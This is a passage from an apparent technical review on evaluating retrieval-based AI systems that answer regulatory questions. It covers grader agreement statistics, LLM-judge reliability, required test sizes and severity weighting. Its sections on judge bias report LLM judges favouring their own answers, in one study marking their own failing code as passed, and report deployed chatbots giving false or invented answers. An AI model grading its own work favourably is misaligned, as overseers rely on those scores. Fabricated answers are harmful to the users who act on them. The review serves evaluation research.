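The system scores zero by this measure, and random guessing scores 25%. A wrong method can still pass by luck. For example, counting the whole balcony would give a threshold of 35.8 square metres and the same "Yes". A third case with 35 square metres of openings would expose that mistake, because its correct answer is "No".

Someone who knows the regulations has to write the question-answer pairs from the full text. If they work only from the passages that the search returned, the reference answers will miss the same exceptions as the system.

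Paired questions can also show when a system has answered the wrong question with a valid quotation. "How often must we inspect the extinguishers?" and "How often must we service them?" need different answers. A system that replies "every month" to both fails the pair, even though it quotes a real rule each time.

### Guidance and copying errors

The Tokyo Fire Department marks its advice with a black diamond. If text extraction drops the symbol, neither the model nor a grounding judge can distinguish the advice from legal requirements. Evaluators can test for this error by asking whether particular measures are compulsory, using equal numbers of binding and advisory items, and grading the answers against the original pages. Developers can reduce the problem by labeling each passage in the index with its legal status.

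Finding copying errors also requires checking the originals, because an answer that repeats an error will match the cited passage. An evaluator can compare a random sample of passages with the official pages. If 1% of passages contain an error, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one. Tables and scanned pages should make up a larger share of the sample, since errors are more likely there.

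The source itself may be wrong or unofficial. Prior and colleagues took their historical texts from a privately run website because Germany has no public, authoritative database of past consolidated laws in machine-readable form. A mistake on that site could enter both the system's index and the reference answers, and the test would then mark an answer that repeats the mistake as correct. Only a comparison with the original amending laws, or an expert who recognised the mistake, would catch it.

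### RAND's test of claims about policy reports

The retrieved text contains clues to some of these errors, such as the word "should" or the phrase "existing buildings only". A careful reader could spot these clues, but an automated grader may miss them. Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, tested whether AI systems could judge claims about reports published by the research institute RAND. The systems had to assign each claim to one of six categories, which separate, for example, unsupported claims, partly inaccurate claims and reasonable inferences. Overall accuracy was between 48% and 54%.

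RAND's summary does not give a score for each system. *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, a post in Pascal's newsletter written by ChatGPT, reports scores of 48% for ordinary RAG, 54% for a graph-based system and 53% for a system that read long documents directly. According to the post, the test covered 240 claims from 14 reports. With so few claims, the six-point gap between the first two systems could easily be chance, so the study is weak evidence for choosing one design over another.

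Accuracy rose to 75–80% when the categories were reduced to two, according to Pascal. The systems could often distinguish roughly correct claims from incorrect ones but could not reliably detect overstatement. In one example, a claim listed several effects of stress on teachers and called them all statistically significant. The graph-based system rated the whole claim true, even though one of the effects was not described as significant in the report. In a regulatory answer, the equivalent mistake would be to list five measures as compulsory when one is only recommended.

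The study covered baseline systems and policy reports, so the percentages may not hold for current models or for regulations. Abdurahaman and colleagues found that automated methods were poor at writing complex claims, and experts had to correct much of the output. An organisation that uses a language model to write its test questions may therefore get few that depend on a qualification or an exception.

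### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer questions from business owners. When asked whether landlords have to accept tenants on rental assistance, it answered no. Quartz pointed out that, according to the city's own website, refusing tenants because they receive rental assistance has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions.

The system probably used retrieval. The city had promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its business web pages, and the chatbot's page included instructions to check answers against the links provided, according to The City (2024). But the published reports do not show which passages the model received for the landlord question. If the model received the page on discrimination, a contradiction check would have caught the error. If the search missed that page, a faithfulness check should have marked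 the claim as unsupported, unless another page seemed to support it. In any of these cases, a test question with a reference answer from the city's housing lawyers would have caught the error.

Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city left the chatbot online after journalists published its mistakes. More than a year and a half later, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot was still in beta testing and did not answer accurately or consistently. Asking each question several times would have revealed the inconsistency. Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and has since removed it, according to City & State (2026).

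### The FDA's Elsa

The US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. According to two senior officials cited in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025), Elsa named a former commissioner as the current one and identified the chief counsel as someone who had left in 2021. Elsa's knowledge cutoff was April 2024, which explains the first error but not the second. Both answers apparently came from the model's memory, and a short set of dated questions would have exposed them.

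A reviewer who uploaded test reports to Elsa and asked about them found only two minor mistakes. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, claimed in Regulatory Focus' *FDA* (2025) that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when it has to cite documents from a library, although it could without one. The evidence on legal research tools contradicts this, since they also cited sources and still made false claims about those sources.

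In July, three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies and could not reach many of the documents needed for reviews (CNN, carried by NBC Palm Springs, 2025). It is unclear whether they were using the document libraries at the time. Looking up each cited study would have caught the invented ones. The agency could test how Elsa behaves when it cannot reach a document by removing documents and counting how often Elsa abstains.

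The FDA's Elsa 4.0, released in May 2026, can search the web and convert scanned documents into searchable text, according to Nextgov's *FDA launches updated AI and consolidated data platform* (2026). Both features could introduce errors that a grounding check would miss. The FDA would need to test web search with questions about superseded guidance, and compare doses and limits in the converted text with the original scans.

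## How far the graders and the test sets can be trusted

Most of the scores described so far depend on an LLM judge or an entailment model, and either can be wrong. Researchers check a grader by having people label a sample of the same claims and comparing the two sets of labels.

### Agreement, kappa and missed errors

The simplest comparison is percent agreement, the share of claims that the grader and a human checker label the same way. It is a poor guide when errors are rare. If a person checks 1,000 claims about fire rules and finds 20 unsupported, a grader that labels every claim as supported would agree with that person 98% of the time while missing all 20 errors.

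| | Person: unsupported | Person: supported |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsupported | 8 | 10 |
| Judge: supported | 12 | 970 |

The judge's labels match the person's on 97.8% of the claims, but the judge misses 12 of the 20 unsupported ones. A program that labelled every claim "supported" would miss all 20 and still match the person's labels on 98%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that could arise by chance:

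kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge labels 98.2% of the claims as supported and the person 98%. Two graders working independently at these rates would agree 96.3% of the time by chance (0.982 × 0.98 + 0.018 × 0.02). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.41. Kappa is 0 for the program that labels every claim as supported and 1 for a perfect grader.

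Two other measures show more directly what the judge gets wrong:

recall = unsupported claims that the judge flags / all unsupported claims

precision = flagged claims that are unsupported / all flagged claims

Here recall is 40% and precision is 44%. Recall usually matters more for safety rules, because staff may recheck the flagged claims but are unlikely to recheck the rest.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly every item has the same label, because a few disagreements can then bring it close to zero. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had judges assess AI advice in regulated fields such as finance, in English and five translations. When asked whether each reply was a refusal, one judge gave matching labels across languages 99.89% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that allows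 more than two graders, was 0.00. In *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), one comparison had 86.7% agreement, a kappa of 0.50 and a score of 0.85 on AC1, another statistic that corrects for chance. Researchers should publish the full table of counts so readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

For the petitioners' questions about fire rules, Chae and colleagues published a table comparing the LLM judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with grades that two of them assigned by hand. The judge agreed with the human grades on 88.3% of the answers, and the table gives a kappa of about 0.74. The judge caught 97% of the wrong answers but also rejected 15% of the correct ones, sometimes because they were accurate but not specific enough.

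That strictness would matter more with a better system. If only 20 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the same judge would flag about 19 of them, along with 147 correct answers. The measured error rate would be about 17% instead of 2%. An evaluator can correct for this:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

With a false-alarm rate of 15%, the formula recovers the true 2%. If the evaluator had estimated the false-alarm rate at 14%, the formula would give 3.2%, so the correction requires a very accurate estimate of the judge's errors.

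Estimating a judge's recall takes a lot of labelling when errors are rare. If 2% of claims are unsupported, a person has to read about 5,000 to find 100. A method that needs less labelling is to plant errors in correct answers, for example by changing "shall" to "may" or 1/30 to 1/20, and count how many the judge detects. Planted errors may be easier to detect than the ones models make, so the result is probably an upper limit on recall.

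### People and GPT-4o at TREC

The largest of these comparisons comes from the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human assessors on answers from 45 systems to questions taken from Bing searches. For each sentence of an answer, GPT-4o and the assessors judged whether the first cited passage gave full, partial or no support.

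The assessors labelled 6,742 sentence-passage pairs without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. Their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time, a kappa of about 0.33. The assessors labelled 2,338 pairs "no support", while GPT-4o gave that label to only 1,211. Of those 2,338 pairs, GPT-4o labelled about 40% "no support", 44% "partial support" and 17% "full support".

These figures assume that the assessors were right, but they were often wrong. Another person relabelled a sample of the disputed pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 51%, with the original assessor on 31% and with neither on the rest. Assessors had overlooked support in the middle of long passages, or seemed to rely on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of a sentence, or labelled a passage as partial support when it only shared the sentence's theme. If the new labels were all correct, and so were those on which GPT-4o and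 the assessors had agreed, GPT-4o was right about 78% of the time and the assessors about 70%. One person's opinion is not enough to settle which was better, but the result casts doubt on treating a single human label as the truth.

On another 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. People may accept a suggested label unless it is plainly wrong, so the rise probably does not mean that GPT-4o did better on those topics. An organisation whose staff review an LLM judge's labels should have them label part of the sample without seeing the judge's labels.

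The judge was much better at ranking systems. Thakur and colleagues report a Kendall's tau above 0.79 between people's scores for the systems and GPT-4o's, meaning that the two put about 90% of pairs of systems in the same order. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a newer judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Its scores followed the assessors' closely for whole systems but varied more on individual questions. A judge like this can help an organisation choose between two products. It is less useful for deciding whether either is safe enough, because that depends on the error rate, which a lenient judge will underestimate.

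### Newer judges and harder cases

Some recent comparisons are much more favourable to the graders. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people checked whether quotations supported 70 clinical claims, and their kappas with the judge were 0.86 and 0.81. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), one annotator found 46 unsupported claims in a sample of 101. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of them and GPT-5.2 missed one.

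Both samples probably make recall look too high, because the researchers selected claims according to a judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 claims as unsupported, 45 of them correctly, and passes the other 950, of which 19 are unsupported. Its true recall is 45/64, or 70%. If an evaluator checks all 50 flagged claims and a random 50 of the others, the sample will contain the 45 errors the judge caught and about one it missed, so recall will appear to be 98%. To avoid this, the evaluator has to count each passed claim in the sample as 19 claims, or draw the sample without looking at the verdicts.

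Partly supported answers are harder to grade than fully supported ones. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested judges on answers that the reference material supported fully, partly or not at all. Accuracy on fully supported answers was at least 94% in every test. On partly supported answers to one set of questions, four judges scored 14.5 to 33 points higher when they assessed the answer as a whole than when they split it into claims. On another set, splitting worked better, mainly because it caught more unsupported answers. An evaluator should therefore test the judge's exact prompt as well as its model, using answers that are right except for one condition or exception.

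The information given to a judge may matter more than the choice of model. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a system that was asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It answered that the passages it was given did not settle the question, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge missed the error in all three attempts when it saw only the answer, but caught it when it also saw the passages.

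Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested three judges of very different prices on a set of support labels. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items passed. Random guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source text and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, so the cheapest judge with the source beat the most expensive one without it. Even with the source, each judge's two error rates averaged more than 20%.

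Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Judges the Judge?* that judges' groundedness scores matched people's less well as answers grew longer, partly because long answers were more often only moderately ungrounded. Regulatory answers with several conditions and exceptions are likely to have the same problem.

### Panels of judges

A panel that takes a majority vote should be more accurate than one judge, provided that its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They labelled pairs of texts as an entailment model does, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly

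k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It was 0.391 here, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. The panel was only 0.2 points more accurate than its best member on one set of items, and less accurate on two others.

Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on, so the correlation may be lower on clearer claims. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar result when judges chose the better of two answers: ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a panel of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the clinical consensus, and its best member alone had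 0.75.

Choosing the panel separately for each answer may help. Li and colleagues trained a program to predict which judges would be reliable on a given answer, and used only those. On groundedness, the selected judges' scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.68 with human scores, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten. The program has to be trained on human labels, and that training carried over only partly to new subjects, so a safety regulator would have to collect labels on its own documents.

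### Judges that favour their own family

An LLM judge may also prefer its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from US physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. On average, each model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked the same answer. All eight favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the models' names reduced the average slightly, so hiding them does not remove the bias.

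A judge model's preference for its own answers can show up in its rankings but not in its scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, presumably because it scored all answers harshly, but it ranked them 2.22 places higher. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear how often the self-rankings were wrong.

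LLM judges can favor their own output even when the grading criteria are precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used programming tasks in which running the code shows whether it passes each test. When a program had failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark it as passed if GPT-5 had written it as if an unrelated model had. These mistakes were rare, since GPT-5 was 97% accurate overall, but nearly all judges showed some self-preference on at least one set of tasks. Using a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

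Some judge models also favor other models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In the NuScale test, where correctness verdicts were unrelated to grounding scores, GPT-4.1 wrote the answers and two of the three judges were also OpenAI models, enough for a majority. An evaluator comparing products should use judges from families that none of the products use, or at least check the judge's scores against human scores separately for each product.

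### Comparisons with experts

Few studies compare judges with people who know the relevant regulations. *EADC* (2026), a test of whether models comply with legal requirements, reports close agreement between its judge and a legal expert, but on only 36 responses. There is more evidence in healthcare. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 134 studies and finds moderate to strong agreement between judges and experts in many settings, though the agreement varies with the task, the criteria and the model.

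The most discouraging result comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), in which language models took the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, the body that decides public procurement disputes. GPT-4o graded their answers using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. It scored all of them higher than the examining committee did and largely overlooked the legal weaknesses the committee found. It gave 90 points to the best answer and 85 to one that was much worse. GPT-4o is old by now, but a newer judge would need the same comparison with human examiners before anyone relied on it.

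A model judge and human graders can give similar average scores while disagreeing on many individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. On a scale of 0 to 2, the average groundedness score was 1.67 from the judge and 1.63 from people. The averages were close because the judge's overly generous and overly harsh verdicts largely cancelled out, but agreement (kappa) was only 0.40. On correctness, kappa was 0.14, and the judge was more generous than people on average.

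Experts also disagree with one another. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts rated each excerpt of AI system documentation for compliance with the EU's AI Act. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, which the researchers consider too low for strong conclusions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three experts agreed on 92% of multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers, yet alpha was only 0.34. Agreement between two of three experts is weak evidence of consensus, because at least two of three people must agree on any yes-or-no question.

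Agreement can also be high because graders share the same gaps in knowledge. Two annotators for *RegDivergence-101* (2026), which tests whether models can spot contradictions between countries' life-science regulations, had a kappa of 0.85. One designs software for regulatory documents, the other manages a clinical-trial product, and neither has formal regulatory credentials. The two people who graded the Korean fire answers had a kappa of 0.88, but they had no specialist legal expertise and relied on the agency's reply. If that reply left out an exception, they could easily have agreed on the wrong label.

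None of these studies had nuclear, aviation or fire inspectors check a judge's verdicts. A regulator that runs such a check should have at least two inspectors label each claim independently and keep the claims they disagree on as a separate group, because a judge that disagrees with one inspector on those claims may be no worse than the other inspector.

### How many questions are enough

A test with no errors does not show that a system makes none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of answering n independent questions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, known as a one-sided 95% bound:

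upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 questions, this is close to 3/n.

| Questions answered without an error | True error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 questions with no errors. With one error, it takes about 4,700 questions, and with two, about 6,300. Small subsets are especially weak evidence. A product that had declined all 18 unanswerable questions in the commercial-product test could still answer up to 15% of such questions.

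The same calculation applies to tests of graders. The judge in *Verifiable by Construction* labelled 30 of the sampled claims as fully supported, and both annotators agreed with all 30 labels. The true error rate for such labels could still be as high as 9.5%.

The table also assumes that the grader catches every error. With a judge whose recall is 40%, as in the first example, 3,000 answers with nothing flagged show only that the error rate is below about 0.25%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take around 7,500 answers with nothing flagged. The bound covers only questions like those in the test, so 3,000 correct answers about definitions are little evidence of how well the system answers questions about exceptions.

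### Why repeated runs do not count as new questions

Systems often make the same mistake on every attempt, as in Julka's tests, so asking 200 questions 15 times each can't replace asking 3,000 different questions.

The formula for judge panels also applies to repeated runs. If the correlation between runs of the same question is 0.8, 15 runs count as about 1.2 independent questions, and the 3,000 answers count as about 246. The upper bound on the error rate after a perfect result is therefore about 1.2% instead of 0.1%. Repeated runs can still show whether a system answers inconsistently, but the evaluator should calculate the error rate and its margin by question.

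Ignoring this correlation can create apparent differences between systems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows the effect with judges' votes, which are correlated in the same way. Treating every vote as independent produced a statistically significant result in 79% of the paper's simulated tests, compared with 52% when each pair of answers counted as one observation.

Variations on a question raise the same problem. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) contains 532 questions about Canadian case law. A model wrote up to eight variations of each starting question, so there are probably fewer than 100 starting questions. Some variations change a fact that may alter the answer, which makes them more informative than rewordings, but 532 is still too high to use in the formula.

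### How the questions are made

In many test sets, a language model writes each question from a passage. Given Article 119, a model might write "How does the decree measure the floor area of a building?" This question uses the article's own words and can be answered without any other article, and its answer is certain to be in the index. The petitioner's question was about a corridor and a windowless floor, and answering it required two decrees. A system that does well on generated questions may do much worse on questions like the petitioner's.

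Evaluators can make generated questions more realistic, within limits. Zhao and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to write as people with different personalities and levels of legal knowledge, but each starting question was still based on one court decision that could answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro then removed about 20% of the questions, including any it classified as overly complex, some of which may have resembled real clients' questions.

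A question built from one document can also penalise valid alternatives, as gold passages do. When experts reviewed the search results for 30 of the Canadian questions, they accepted many documents that the test had counted as wrong. Counting these documents as correct raised the systems' ranking scores substantially, but recall fell for most systems because there were now more documents to find.

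Questions from real users, such as the 876 petitions to the Korean fire agency, avoid some of these biases but may seldom cover rare and dangerous situations. Evaluators can add questions about those situations by taking exceptions from the regulations and describing a building or machine to which each applies, without using the regulation's wording. They should report results for the two groups separately, because a combined average would depend on how many questions of each kind they included.

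The same applies to unanswerable questions. Those built around an absent term, like the one about BNP, are probably easier to decline than near misses, in which only part of the evidence is missing. An evaluator can create near misses by withholding a necessary provision, as Chae and colleagues did, after checking that no annex or guide repeats it. Suppose a system declines 99% of questions with an absent term and 50% of near misses. It declines 94% overall if one question in ten is a near miss, and about 75% if half are. Asking each near-miss question again with the provision restored shows whether the system declines because the evidence is missing or because the question is difficult.

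### Weighting errors by severity

An ordinary error rate counts a wrong drug dose and a wrong section heading equally. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions. System A gives six wrong headings, and system B gives one wrong heading and one wrong dose. B has the lower error rate, 2% against 6%, but a hospital would probably prefer A.

A severity-weighted score gives each error a weight that reflects the harm it could do:

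weighted loss = sum of the weights of all errors / number of answers

| Weight of a wrong heading | Weight of a wrong dose | Loss, system A | Loss, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.06 | 1.01 |

System A is better if a wrong dose is more than five times as bad as a wrong heading. Most people would accept that a wrong dose is that much worse, but many comparisons are harder to judge. Experts may disagree about whether missing a fire inspection is three times or thirty times as bad as buying the wrong extinguisher, as much as they disagree about compliance. Someone who sets the weights after seeing the results can often set them to favor a chosen system.

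The weights also cannot depend only on the type of mistake. A wrong heading is usually harmless, but if it places a rule for existing buildings under "New buildings", the reader may apply the wrong standard. A tenfold overdose that any pharmacist would notice may do less harm than a small error that nobody catches. Whoever assigns the weights therefore needs to consider what a reader would do with each answer.

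HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, weights each criterion, and some criteria deduct points for bad content. Pombal and colleagues found that judges were more biased towards their own answers on these negative criteria than on positive ones. If the same is true of regulatory tests, a judge may be most likely to miss the most heavily penalised errors in its own answers. An evaluator should therefore measure the judge's recall separately for severe errors, perhaps by planting wrong doses and thresholds.

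Heavy weights also make the result depend on very few answers. With a weight of 100, one wrong dose in 100 answers raises the loss by a full point, so a system's rank may depend on whether the test includes the one dose it gets wrong. A regulator can reduce these problems by fixing the weights before the test, trying a range of them, and publishing the number of errors in each class next to the weighted score. It can also set a separate limit on errors in the most serious class, but the test then needs enough questions in that class. A system that makes no mistakes on 60 questions about doses could still get 5% of all such questions wrong.
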